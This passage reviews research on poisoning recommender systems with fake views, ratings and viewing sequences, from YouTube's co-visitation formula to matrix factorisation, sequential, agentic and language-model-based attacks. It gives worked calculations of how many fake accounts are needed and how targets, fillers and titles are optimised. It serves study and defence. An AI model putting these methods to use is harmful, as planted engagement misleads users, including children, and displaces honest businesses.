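This was an early demonstration that fake viewing could reach particular people through what they had publicly liked. But the accounts were easier to influence than most real ones would be, because their histories were only 100 videos long. The planted views of Xing and colleagues had tended to have less effect on accounts with longer histories. Each of the 25 accounts had also watched a random selection of videos, whereas a real audience, such as children who watch the same cartoon, shares many anchors. An attacker could therefore reach many members of a real audience by linking the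 target to a few videos.

### The ethics of testing on real users

Strangers who had not agreed to take part could see the manipulated recommendations in every test except the one with 25 accounts. Yang and colleagues argued that no known method could produce their results without some effect on the real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that the study was exempt from review by their university's research ethics board. In their view, the only risk to users was that some recommendations would result from the attack.

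That account leaves out the people whose items were on the lists. The researchers tried to push 20 randomly chosen items per site off recommendation lists, including real restaurants on Yelp and real people's profiles on LinkedIn. Promotion does similar harm, because a video that enters a full list displaces another. The harm to any one business over three weeks was probably slight, but its owner could not have known about it. Later researchers have had the same difficulty, which helps explain why most evidence on poisoning comes from stored data.

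### Hiding exact view counts

In simulation, attackers with less information did less damage, so a service could defend itself by showing a range instead of the exact number of views. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a video with 3,827 views would display "3,500+" if the service used steps of 500, or "2,000+" with steps of 2,000. Viewers would still know roughly how popular the video was.

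The researchers tried steps of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 in their simulated service, with a medium-knowledge attacker who guessed a random number within each displayed range. Steps of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, to roughly what an attacker with no view counts could achieve.

The simulated popularity figures help to explain this result. About 95% of items had fewer than 2,000 views, so steps of that size put nearly all items in the same lowest range. On a real service, ranges this wide would hide some useful information, such as the difference between a video that nobody has watched and one with a small but loyal following. The attack would still have 60% of its effect.

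The live results are consistent with this, since the attack worked better on YouTube, which showed view counts, than on the four sites that did not. But those sites also differed in list length, number of items and recommendation method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of view counts. An attacker can also monitor the recommendation lists and add co-visitations until the target appears, so hiding view counts makes the attack less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

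### How YouTube has changed

The main limit on all of these results is that the formula describes YouTube's design in 2010. Google had published a replacement by the time of the attack paper. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one neural network that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether their attack would work on this newer system.

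*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that still counted co-visitations. One of its methods retrieved videos according to how often people had watched them together with the current video. Other methods matched the video's topic or used the person's viewing history. The system pooled a few hundred candidates from all these methods, and a neural network ranked them.

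The ranker predicted several reactions to each candidate, including whether the person would click on it, how long they would watch, and whether they would like or dismiss it. It combined these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. The 45 fake co-visitations might still have made the disturbing video a candidate beside the cartoon, but it would then have needed a higher score than candidates from the other methods, and that score depended on predictions that are not in the co-visitation formula.

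The shift continued in 2025, when He and colleagues introduced their language-model recommender at YouTube and compared it with the best retrieval model already in use, which was also a neural network. Videos that people watch together still influence the codes that the newer model uses, as the first section explained. The newer model also recommends a wider range of videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of the recommendations shown on screen was 2.6 times as high as for the older model among long videos, and 13 times as high among short ones. Less popular videos therefore probably still have a chance of being recommended. However, attackers no longer have a simple published formula for the number of false views they need.

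*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a later live replication. The researchers studied YouTube, Yelp, the shopping site Taobao and a Chinese app store, 360 App Market. They considered an attacker who alters unencrypted web pages on their way to visitors, for instance over public Wi-Fi, so that each visitor's browser opens chosen items in the background. The false co-visitations then come from many real people's browsers. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested fake co-visitations with their own automated program instead of strangers' browsers. They concluded that manipulation was "feasible and sometimes effective", which is more cautious than what Yang and colleagues concluded.

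They also used public information to train models to predict whether one item would appear on another's recommendation list. On all four sites, the best predictor was how many recommendations the two items already shared. This would be expected if co-visitations still mattered, although two videos on the same topic might share recommendations for other reasons. YouTube also tended to recommend videos from the same publisher as the one being watched, so a target video on an unrelated channel would start at a disadvantage that the 2010 formula does not include.

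*Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack in online shopping, called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks create a false connection between popular products and low-quality ones. The popular product serves as the anchor, as the cartoon does in the example. This suggests that the method can threaten other recommenders that learn from items people visit together, not only YouTube's old formula.

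No one appears to have published a live test of fake co-visitations on YouTube's current system, so the tests by Yang and colleagues remain the most detailed public evidence of how this attack performed on the site. They cannot establish how many fake co-visitations the attack would need today, or whether any number would be enough.

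## Fake viewers in models that infer taste

Some recommenders learn embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing users and items, by adjusting the numbers until they fit the viewing records as a whole. An attacker has no single count to overtake in such a system, but fake viewers can still move a target video towards an audience because their records help determine the video's numbers.

### Predicting interest from two lists of numbers

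The standard way to learn these lists is matrix factorisation. The records form a table, or matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each video. Most cells are empty because each user has watched only a tiny fraction of the videos. Matrix factorisation finds an embedding for every row and column so that together they reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. It then estimates each empty cell from the dot product of the embeddings for its row and column, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

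Suppose each embedding has two numbers. A child's is (0.9, 0.1), the cartoon's is (1, 0) and a cookery programme's is (0.1, 0.9). The child's score is 0.9 for the cartoon and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for the cookery programme, so the system recommends the cartoon. The first number comes to represent cartoons because cartoons share many of their viewers, without anyone labelling it.

In the version that Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, set out to attack, training looks for the embeddings that make this total as small as possible:

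Σ (r_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ × (Σ |x_u|² + Σ |y_i|²)

Here r_ui is the rating that user u gave item i, x_u is the user's embedding and y_i is the item's. The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the recorded ratings. The rest is regularisation, a penalty on large values in the embeddings, and λ sets its strength. This penalty keeps an item's embedding close to zero until enough people have rated the item.

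### How many fake viewers it takes

If the users' embeddings stay fixed, the best embedding for a target item t satisfies

λ × y_t = Σ (r_ut − x_u · y_t) × x_u

where the sum covers everyone who has rated the target. Each viewer who likes the target more than the model predicts pulls its embedding towards their own taste. The attacker therefore wants accounts with the audience's taste. The model infers an account's taste from its history, so an account that watches what the audience watches ends up with a similar embedding. When it also watches the target, it pulls the target towards the audience.

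This example uses one number per embedding to keep the arithmetic easy. The audience and the fake viewers both have a taste of 1. A viewer who likes the target counts as a 1, and a viewer who rejects it counts as a 0. λ is 5, and a video needs a score above 0.8 to get onto the audience's recommendation lists.

If n fake viewers like a target that nobody else has seen, the equation becomes 5y = n(1 − y), so

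y = n / (n + 5)

Because the audience's taste is 1, y is also the score the audience gets for the target. Five fake viewers raise it to 0.5, ten to 0.67 and 20 to exactly 0.8, so 21 are enough.

Now suppose that 80 genuine viewers with this taste have already tried the target and rejected it. Each of them pulls the score back towards zero, and the equation becomes 5y = n(1 − y) − 80y, so

y = n / (n + 85)

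The attacker now needs more than 340 fake viewers, about 16 times as many. The first fake viewer raises this target's score by only 1/86, compared with 1/6 for an unseen target.

Obscure items are therefore easier to move than well-known ones, and each genuine viewer who says they dislike a video makes the attack harder.

The example uses a model that learns only from recorded ratings, so people who have never seen the target don't affect its score. Many systems that learn from views also treat each unwatched video as weak evidence that the viewer isn't interested. Hu and colleagues give an unwatched show a weight of 1 and a show watched once in full a weight of 41. With these weights and an audience of 10,000 who have not seen the target, n fake viewers produce a score of 41n / (41n + 10,005), so the attacker needs 977 of them to pass 0.8.

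The real number would probably be lower, because the same weak evidence also counts against every other video that most of the audience has not watched, which lowers the score needed to get onto a list. If the cut-off were 0.2, then 62 fake viewers would be enough. But in this kind of model, an audience twice as large requires about twice as many fake viewers.

### Profiles designed by hand

The example assumes that the fake accounts already have the audience's taste. In practice, an attacker has to choose what each account watches or rates besides the target. Researchers call these filler items, and at first chose them with simple rules.

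Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two kinds of fake profile on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people. The ratings came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. Both kinds of profile gave the target films the top score. Random profiles gave every other film a random score from a bell curve centred on 3.6 out of 5, the site's overall average. Average profiles centred each score on that film's own average, which sites often publish.

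Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 of these profiles and counted how many of 22 target films appeared in each person's top 40. They tested two recommenders, neither of which used matrix factorisation. One based its recommendations on the 20 people whose ratings were most similar to a person's own. Before the attack, the average list contained 0.57 target films. With 100 random profiles it contained about 10, and with 100 average profiles about 11.5. Average profiles worked better because they resembled more real users.

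The other recommender compared films instead of people, and was much harder to influence. Its lists held 0.24 target films on average before the attack and never more than about 0.8 afterwards. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues explain why in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a workshop paper from January 2005. An attacker writes a fake user's whole history, but can only add ratings to an existing film's history.

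Every fake account in these attacks rated every film on the site, which Lam and Riedl acknowledged would be easy to spot. Their results still support the point about obscure items. In the recommender that compared people, less popular films gained more, and popularity explained 87% of the variation in gains. In the recommender that compared films, popularity made no clear difference.

Burke and colleagues added the bandwagon profile, which combines the target with a few best-sellers. A few items get most of the attention, so a profile full of best-sellers has something in common with almost everybody. They also described a segment profile, which uses items popular with one group.

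Random and bandwagon profiles are easy to adapt to video, where a fake account can play random videos or current hits. An average profile has no exact counterpart when the records contain only views, because there is no average score to copy.

### Choosing the fake data by optimisation

A hand-made profile takes no account of how the recommender will learn from it. Later researchers instead treated the choice of fake data as the two-level problem described in the second section, which for a promotion attack is:

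choose F to maximise HR_t(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(R and F together; θ)

The first line describes the attacker's search, and the second describes the platform's training. F is the fake data, R is the genuine data, θ is the model's parameters, L is the model's training error, and HR_t is the target's hit ratio. The attacker must also stay within a budget of fake accounts and filler items.

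An attacker cannot try every possible combination of fake views. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) point out in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* that every pairing of a fake account with an item is a yes-or-no choice. Ten fake accounts and 1,000 videos make 10,000 choices, and the number of possible combinations has more than 3,000 digits. Testing each combination would also require retraining the model.

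Another difficulty is that the hit ratio changes in jumps. If a change in the fake data moves the target from 50th place to 11th for every user, the hit ratio for a top-ten list is still zero, so the attacker cannot tell that the change helped. Researchers therefore use a smoother measure instead. Fang and colleagues measure how far the target's score falls below the score of each of the ten items on a user's list, apply a curve that flattens out for large gaps, and add up the results across all users.

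They also let the fake ratings take any value during the search and turn them back into whole numbers at the end. This lets them use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction improves the result. In Tang and colleagues' procedure, the attacker trains a model on the genuine and fake data, calculates how a small change in each fake entry would affect the target, adjusts the entries, converts them back to ones and zeros, and trains again.

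The calculation in the middle of this loop is the hard part. A fake view changes the numbers the model learns, which then change everybody's scores. In many models, this is the only way a fake view can affect recommendations. Tang and colleagues found that earlier work had treated the trained model as if the fake data had not influenced it. They worked out the exact calculation for matrix factorisation, along with two approximations that need less computation, and showed that attacks using the exact calculation could do considerably more damage.

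Fang and colleagues built the fake accounts one at a time and assumed that a small change in a fake rating would leave genuine users' embeddings unchanged. Under that assumption, a formula gives the resulting shift in an item's embedding without retraining. When each embedding is a single number, the formula gives the same 1/6 and 1/86 as the worked example.

Fang and colleagues also used influence functions to decide which genuine users to concentrate on. An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training record were removed, without retraining the model. It combines how strongly the record affects the model's parameters with how easily those parameters can change, given all the other records. They added up the estimates for each genuine user's ratings, picked the 400 users with the most influence on the target's predicted scores, and designed the fake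 accounts around them.

### Attacking a stand-in

An outsider has to run these methods on a surrogate model, trained on whatever data is available, and hope that fake data designed to change its recommendations will also change those of the real recommender.

Tang and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for using the same model as both surrogate and victim. Such experiments give an upper limit on the damage because the attacker has in effect practised on the real system.

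In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the victim uses a different model from the one the attack was designed against. They designed fake users against one matrix factorisation model, using MovieLens data and five randomly chosen target films. When the victim used the same model, the films' hit ratio rose by 32% relative to its level before the attack. On three other recommenders, the same fake users raised it by 16%, 18% and 22%, so the attack lost about a third to a half of its effect.

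To address this, Xie and colleagues add a third level to the optimisation. At each step, their method shifts the surrogate's numbers slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake data against the shifted model. Fake data that still works after these shifts should depend less on the details of one model, and they report that it transfers significantly better.

The newest attacks are also designed to adapt while they run. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a coordinating AI agent to direct worker agents, which switch roles to suit different types of recommender. Their attack promoted its targets more effectively than earlier methods did with the same number of fake accounts.

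### Results from 2020 and 2021

Results varied widely between two sets of experiments from this period. Fang and colleagues tested their attack on matrix factorisation using star ratings of music on Amazon and businesses on Yelp. Each fake account rated the target and 20 filler items, and the attacker knew all the data and the model's settings. They mainly compared their attack with two earlier optimised attacks on matrix factorisation, which were designed to change predictions throughout the ratings table instead of concentrating on top-ten lists.

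Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Retraining a neural network for every small change in the fake data would take too long, so they trained a surrogate model normally, then trained it further until it favoured the target, as the real system would after a successful attack. They used this altered model to predict which items a new fake user would probably like, and took the top 30 as filler items. After adding that user to the data, they repeated the process for the next one, making items they had already used less likely to be chosen again.

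The table gives the average hit ratio for randomly chosen target items in top-ten lists.

| Attack | Data | Genuine users | Fake accounts | Before | After | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Amazon music | 8,844 | 44 (0.5%) | 0.17% | 15.2% | 10.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | Yelp | 11,534 | 58 (0.5%) | 0.15% | 22.6% | 17.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | Yelp | 11,534 | 577 (5%) | 0.15% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
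| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens, small set | 943 | 47 (5%) | 0.25% | 1.51% | 0.90% |
| Huang and colleagues | Last.fm | 701 | 35 (5%) | 0.24% | 2.43% | 2.16% |
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens, large set | 6,040 | 302 (5%) | 0.17% | 0.99% | 0.80% |

On Yelp, 58 fake accounts put the target on the lists of about 2,600 more people. On the large MovieLens set, 302 fake accounts reached only about 50 more people. In all three of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the attack used more fake accounts than the number of genuine users it gained.

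The models and datasets differ in several ways, and the treatment of missing records is probably an important one. The model that Fang and colleagues attacked ignores people who have not rated the target, as in the example where 21 fake viewers were enough. Huang and colleagues reduced their data to ones for items that a user had rated and zeros for everything else. Records of views on a video platform look more like Huang and colleagues' data, so the striking results on Yelp are a poor guide to what fake viewing would achieve there.

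Optimising the fake accounts also helped less than the headline figures suggest. On Yelp, with 0.5% fake accounts, designing them around the 400 most influential users gave a hit ratio of 22.6%, compared with 23.0% when designing them around all users. On Amazon music, focusing on influential users raised the hit ratio slightly, from 13.6% to 15.2%. On Last.fm, the best baseline was the old random profile, which came close to Huang and colleagues' method. Much of the effect there came from having 35 extra accounts listen to the target artist.

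The method made more difference for unpopular items. On the small MovieLens set, it raised the hit ratio of films with fewer than six ratings from zero to 2.06%, compared with 0.33% for the best baseline. Randomly chosen films reached only 1.51%. On the other two datasets, unpopular items rose by a larger factor than random ones but still ended up with lower hit ratios, because they started lower.

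Huang and colleagues also tested attackers with less information. An attacker with only 30% of the ratings in the large MovieLens set achieved a hit ratio of 0.92%, close to the 0.99% reached with all of them. Fake users designed for one neural network also worked on versions with a different number of layers, but this is a mild test of transfer, since the rest of the design was the same.

Both groups also tested their attacks against simple detectors of fake accounts, and the attacks still partly worked. Neither group attacked the large models trained on viewing sequences that platforms such as YouTube now use.

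### Does an attacker need 1% of all users?

Fake accounts made up between 0.3% and 5% of users in these experiments. A common objection is that nobody could run that large a share of the accounts on a large platform. To reach 1%, an attacker would need 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users and ten million on one with a billion.

*IndirectAD*, from November 2025, answers this objection. Its attack uses the trigger item described in the first section, an intermediate item that the audience will accept more readily than the target. Suppose the target is the disturbing video and the trigger is a little-known cartoon in the same style as the one the children already watch. A few fake accounts can get the trigger onto the children's lists because it is already close to their taste. If the same accounts also watch the disturbing video, they pull its embedding towards the trigger's.

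To find a trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the data, tries one round of optimisation on each candidate item, and keeps the one that responds best. The attacker starts each fake profile with the trigger, the target and random items, then adjusts the profiles through further optimisation that gives equal weight to promoting the trigger and the target.

The main comparison was with the direct attack of Tang and colleagues. The audience was a group of users with similar histories, and the recommendation lists had 20 places. On Amazon book data with about 22,000 users, ten fake accounts (0.1% of the users available to the attacker) raised the target's hit ratio from zero to 1.14%, and five accounts (0.05%) raised it to 0.38%. The direct attack did not raise it with either number of accounts. On data from the games shop Steam, seven fake accounts raised the hit ratio from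 zero to 0.83%, and the direct attack again did not raise it.

These figures are for a matrix factorisation recommender, like the surrogate. Fake accounts designed using that surrogate also worked on two neural recommenders. With ten fake accounts in the book data, the hit ratio was 0.76% on both.

Choosing the trigger well accounted for about half of the effect. When the researchers simply picked an item that the audience already ranked much higher than other users did, ten fake accounts achieved 0.53% instead of 1.14%. This was still more than the direct attack achieved, which is good evidence that the indirect approach itself helps.

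The evidence for success at 0.05% is weaker because it depends on very few people. The book results in the main comparison are all multiples of one in 1,050, so 1.14% appears to represent 12 hits and 0.38% four. On the MovieLens data, 0.05% was a single fake account. The attack raised the hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the two halves of the same comparison differed by more than that without any attack (5.82% and 5.36%).

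A separate test on the book data used randomly chosen users as the audience and reported how much the results varied. The direct attack did not fail in this test, reaching 0.31% with ten fake accounts, while the indirect attack reached 0.74%. With five accounts, they reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the margin of variation. The trigger clearly helped with ten accounts (0.1%), but its advantage with five (0.05%) is uncertain.

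Popular books also gained more than little-known ones, which the simple example does not predict. With ten fake accounts, target books in the most popular quarter of the catalogue gained between 0.17 and 0.47 percentage points, depending on their popularity and the recommender. Targets in the other three quarters gained between 0.05 and 0.15. The matrix factorisation model in these tests counts unwatched items as weak evidence against them, so a little-known book's score has to rise a lot before the book is recommended, even though few people have rejected it.

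A percentage of all users may be the wrong measure of the attacker's budget. In the worked example, people with unrelated tastes have no effect on the score, so the attacker only has to outweigh the evidence from the audience. An audience of 10,000 requires the same number of fake viewers on a platform with a million users as on one with a billion. Real embeddings do not separate tastes this neatly, so the number would probably rise somewhat with platform size. But an attacker with a narrow audience could need fake viewers equal to far less than 1% of all users, even without a trigger.

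If the required share stayed the same at every scale, an attacker on a service with a billion users would need 500,000 fake accounts, even at the lower figure of 0.05%. The largest dataset in the *IndirectAD* experiments had about 32,000 users, so the experiments do not establish whether the number of accounts or the share of users matters more on a much larger platform.

The experiments also added the fake profiles directly to stored data. An attacker targeting a live service would have to pay for the accounts and get past systems that look for bots, unusual timing and coordinated fraud. *IndirectAD* did not test its attack against a live service's defences and warns that its results are not direct evidence of what would happen on a commercial platform.

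## Fake viewing sequences in next-video prediction

A sequential recommender learns from the order in which people watch videos, which matrix factorisation ignores. An attacker can therefore have fake accounts play videos in a chosen sequence, so that the recommender learns to predict the target video straight after a particular one.

### Counting what comes next

The simplest sequential recommender keeps a tally of transitions. For each video, it records which videos people played immediately afterwards, and it estimates the chance that video j follows video i as

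P(j after i) = n_ij / n_i

Here n_ij is the number of times people played j straight after i, and n_i is the number of recorded plays of any video straight after i. The system recommends the videos with the highest chances of being played next.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 continuations after video A, with 20 going to the tenth most common next video and none to the target. If fake accounts play A and then the target 25 times, the target has 25 of 1,025 continuations, or 2.4%. The video in tenth place has just under 2%, so the target enters the top ten. Only 21 fake sequences were needed, and the other four leave a small margin in case genuine viewers add to the other video's count.

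Co-visitation counts pairs of videos in either order, but a transition tally records which came first, so playing the target and then A does not make the target more likely to be recommended to viewers of A. The number of fake sequences needed does not depend on the target's own popularity, because the system divides every count by the number of continuations after A.

A recommender can also base its prediction on the last two videos watched instead of only the last one. Suppose the pair "A, then B" is rarer and has only 100 recorded continuations, and the tenth most common next video accounts for two of them. Three fake sequences of "A, then B, then target" are then enough to put the target in the top ten.

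A more specific context takes fewer fake sequences to capture, but it reaches fewer people. In this example, viewers finish A ten times as often as they finish B straight after A. In both contexts, tenth place takes 2% of the continuations and the attacker has to plant slightly more than that share, so the number of fake sequences per viewer reached is about the same. The more specific attack is smaller because it leaves out everyone who didn't watch B, which suits an attacker who only wanted viewers of both videos.

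Exact counting soon runs out of data because a catalogue of 100,000 videos has ten billion possible ordered pairs, most of which no one will have watched. The tally provides no basis for predictions about those pairs, and longer histories are even less likely to repeat exactly.

### From exact matches to similar histories

Neural recommenders avoid this problem by learning from similar histories. Many use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It starts with an embedding for each video in the history, adjusted for the video's position. It then compares the latest video with the earlier ones and gives every video in the history a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If a child watched the cartoon, a bread-making video and another episode of the cartoon, the weights might be 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The model averages the embeddings using these weights, usually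 repeats the process in several layers, and ends up with one embedding for the whole history. Each candidate video's score is the dot product of its own embedding and the history's embedding.

To train such a model, the platform turns each viewing history into a series of training examples. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model predicts the second item from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A fake account that plays 15 videos therefore supplies 14 examples, and the attacker chooses the video that the model learns to predict in each one.

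Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, write out how one common training method changes a video's embedding when that video is the right answer. In the notation used here, the step for a target t is

y_t ← y_t + α × (1 − σ(Δ)) × h

Here h is the embedding of the viewing history, y_t is the embedding of the target video, and α sets the step size. Δ is the target's score minus the score of a video the person didn't watch, and σ converts Δ to a number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.5 when the two videos score equally and about 0.12 when the target is ahead by 2, so each further repetition changes the model less.

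The step moves the target video's embedding towards h, the fake history's embedding, which raises the target's score for every history with a similar embedding. If h is (0.9, 0.1), one step raises the target's score for the fake history by an amount proportional to 0.82. For a child whose history has the embedding (0.8, 0.3), the increase is proportional to 0.75, even though no fake account watched that sequence. For a cookery fan whose history has the embedding (0.1, 0.9), it is proportional to 0.18.

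A tally of matching sequences therefore no longer predicts the effect of the fake ones. Fake sequences can influence recommendations for people whose histories match none of them, but genuine viewing after similar histories also counts against the target video. Three fake sequences might have no visible effect on a model that has learned from thousands of similar genuine ones, even if nobody else has watched that exact pair of videos.

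### The attacks of 2020 and 2023

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues generated fake histories with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. At each step, the program picked a group of similar items, and the fake account visited one of them at random. The reward was the estimated rise in the targets' scores for the intended audience.

The program was trained on a simulator that combined several recommenders, because outsiders get little feedback from a real service, which may take hours or days to retrain. To avoid retraining the simulator, the researchers estimated each fake history's effect with influence functions, a method Fang and colleagues also used. The attacker didn't know how the target recommender worked but could see every user's full history.

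The data covered 22,363 users and 12,101 beauty products on Amazon. Fake accounts equal in number to 3% of the users made 15 visits each. Genuine users averaged 6.5 recorded actions, so the fake accounts added about 7% to the genuine activity.

The researchers tried to promote 20 target items to 20 chosen users. After the attack on a recommender that combined matrix factorisation with transition patterns, an average of about 5.5% of the chosen users had a target item in their top ten. The exact percentage is not very reliable because there were only 20 chosen users. Across the two recommenders tested, the attack reached over eight times as many of them as the best simple method, which paired target items with popular ones.

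The attack's advantage over simple methods was larger against the recommender that took viewing order into account than against the one that ignored it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model able to learn more complicated patterns can also learn the ones an attacker plants. By this reasoning, a better recommender may be easier to poison, but two recommenders and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

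*Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (2023) moved the attack to an earlier stage of training. In self-supervised learning, a model first learns general patterns from the histories themselves. For example, it might learn to give similar embeddings to two versions of one history with different items removed. The platform then builds its recommender on that model, so false patterns learned at this stage carry over to the recommender.

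The attacker in that work knew nothing about the model's design and never queried it. With a small number of fake users, the target reached real users thousands of times as often as before. Almost nobody sees an unpopular item before an attack, so even an increase that large can still mean few viewers. When Zhao and colleagues later re-ran the method with 1% fake users, the target appeared in the top ten for 2.5% to 4.3% of users, depending on the data and the recommender.

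### Promoting the target without spoiling the list

An attack can damage the rest of a recommendation list. Zhao and colleagues explained why by examining the objective that many earlier attacks use, which is to make the target outscore the items already on a user's list. Each optimization step pulls the target's embedding towards the user and pushes away the listed items, which are the ones the user is most likely to want.

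Their "dual-promotion" attack tries to bring the target level with the user's favourites instead. It minimises

Σ (score of listed item − score of target)²

This sum is zero when the target matches the items on the list, so pushing the target further ahead brings no reward. A second term pulls the target towards those items and away from everything else.

The formula protects favourites less completely than its name suggests. When a favourite scores 0.9 and the target 0.1, the quickest way to close the gap is to raise the target's score and lower the favourite's together. The damage is limited because the formula stops pushing the scores once they meet, and because the attacker also trains the surrogate model to predict genuine choices at the same time.

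The surrogate then generates the fake histories. It starts from a random item, recommends several next items, adds one of them to the history and repeats. A surrogate trained to favour the target tends to choose it repeatedly, which wastes plays that could have linked the target to other items, so the researchers made the surrogate favour varied histories. This raised the target's hit ratio from 4.6% to 5.5% on sports goods and from 3.3% to 4.0% on beauty products, but made little difference on toys.

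The attacker could see 10% of the genuine interactions and promoted one unpopular item. The table shows results for SASRec, a widely used transformer recommender, with fake accounts equal in number to 1% of users. Percentages in the table refer to top-ten lists.

| Amazon data | Genuine users | Fake accounts | Target before | Target paired with popular items | Target after 2023 attack | Target after dual promotion | Genuine next item, before and after dual promotion |
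|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 22,363 | 224 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 7.7%, 7.3% |
| Sports | 35,598 | 356 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 3.7%, 3.6% |
| Toys | 19,412 | 194 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 8.3%, 8.2% |

In the sports goods data, 356 fake accounts put the target item on about 2,100 genuine users' recommendation lists. The target appeared on more lists than the item each user actually chose next, which the recommender listed for only 3.6% of users. Simply pairing the target with popular items hardly worked.

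The attack's surrogate model was also SASRec, so these results come from conditions that favoured the attack. Most of the effect remained against CL4SRec, a recommender that adds self-supervised learning, where the target reached between 3.2% and 4.3% of users.

The evidence that dual promotion preserves people's real preferences is weaker. On toys, the 2023 attack reduced accuracy slightly less than dual promotion did. The clearest difference came from one case, CL4SRec on beauty products. Without an attack, the genuine next item made the top ten for 7.6% of users. That share fell to 3.7% under the 2023 attack and to 7.3% under dual promotion.

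Keeping the rest of the list intact gives users and engineers less reason to investigate, but accuracy was a poor way to detect promotion in these experiments anyway. On beauty products, fake accounts that chose items at random reduced SASRec's accuracy about as much as dual promotion did, but barely promoted the target.

### When the recommender can read titles

A recommender built on a language model can represent a person's history as text. The platform gives the model an instruction, such as "Name the item this person will want next," followed by the titles of what the person has watched or bought. The model then outputs a title.

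Because the model has already been trained on text, it can use the title to recommend a video that has almost no viewing records. For example, it may recommend an obscure video called "Ten easy sourdough loaves" to bakers. Fake viewing meant to steer the video to a different audience then has to counteract the title's effect. But an attacker who uploaded the video can also change its title.

Several of the researchers behind the dual-promotion attack combined the two approaches in the Prompt-Unknown Dual-poisoning Attack (PUDA), described in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They assume that the attacker cannot see the model or the platform's instruction, but can request a limited number of recommendations.

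In PUDA, the attacker first tries to guess the instruction. A language model proposes several candidates that would explain a sample of real histories and the choices that followed. The attacker scores each candidate on a surrogate model, combines the two best, varies the highest-scoring ones, and stops when the best score no longer improves. In the experiments, the surrogate had about a third as many parameters as the recommender under attack and was trained on 20% of the genuine interactions.

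The language model then rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the surrogate often recommends. The new title for an eyebrow pencil kept the brand and colour but added the pencil's weight and a mention that it was long-wearing. The surrogate also helps to write the fake accounts' histories, each starting from a popular item.

On Amazon beauty products, the PUDA attack raised the targets' hit ratio, the share of users whose top-ten lists included them, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. In a dataset of 40,226 users, that is about sixteen people instead of four. The attacker used about 800 fake accounts, equal to 2% of the user base, to reach the additional twelve. On Goodreads book data, the targets never appeared in a top-ten list, with or without the attack. In lists of 50, PUDA's hit ratio was 0.0657%, and an older method that only inserted punctuation into titles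 did equally well without fake accounts.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these recommenders remain highly vulnerable. The relative gains support only the narrower conclusion that the attack has an effect. In absolute terms, it was very inefficient. The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset, which made the task hard.

The experiments also tested four older ways of altering titles, with and without fake accounts that chose items at random. Adding the accounts increased the hit ratio in lists of 50 for all four methods on beauty products and on Steam games. On Goodreads, it raised the ratio for only two of the four and lowered it for the others. Fake behaviour can therefore strengthen the effect of a changed title, but these comparisons don't measure its effect when the title is unchanged.

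### Adding pictures

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does include that test. The attack's main victim was VIP5, a multimodal recommender that combines item descriptions, images and users' histories.

When a model uses both text and images, an attacker who changes only an item's text may leave a picture that still shows what the item really is, and vice versa. VENOMREC therefore changes both together, making small edits to the target's text and image features that move the pair towards the average embedding of popular items in its category. After each round, it checks which words and parts of the image now influence the model most. Compromised accounts carry the altered content into the training data along with false histories.

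The attacker controlled 0.1% of users, or about 39 in the Amazon clothing data. Before the attack, the target appeared on nobody's list. Guan and colleagues then added the attack's components one at a time.

| What the attacker changed | Users with target in top five | In top ten | In top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 1.4% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Behaviour and image | 3.5% | 8.8% | 41.7% |
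| Behaviour, image and text, edited separately | 7.2% | 16.5% | 56.2% |
| Behaviour, image and text, edited together | 11.6% | 26.0% | 71.7% |

False viewing histories alone achieved more than a third of the full attack's effect in lists of 20, but only about an eighth in lists of five or ten. Guan and colleagues interpret this to mean that false histories can get an item into a longer list, but the item's content determines whether it reaches the top.

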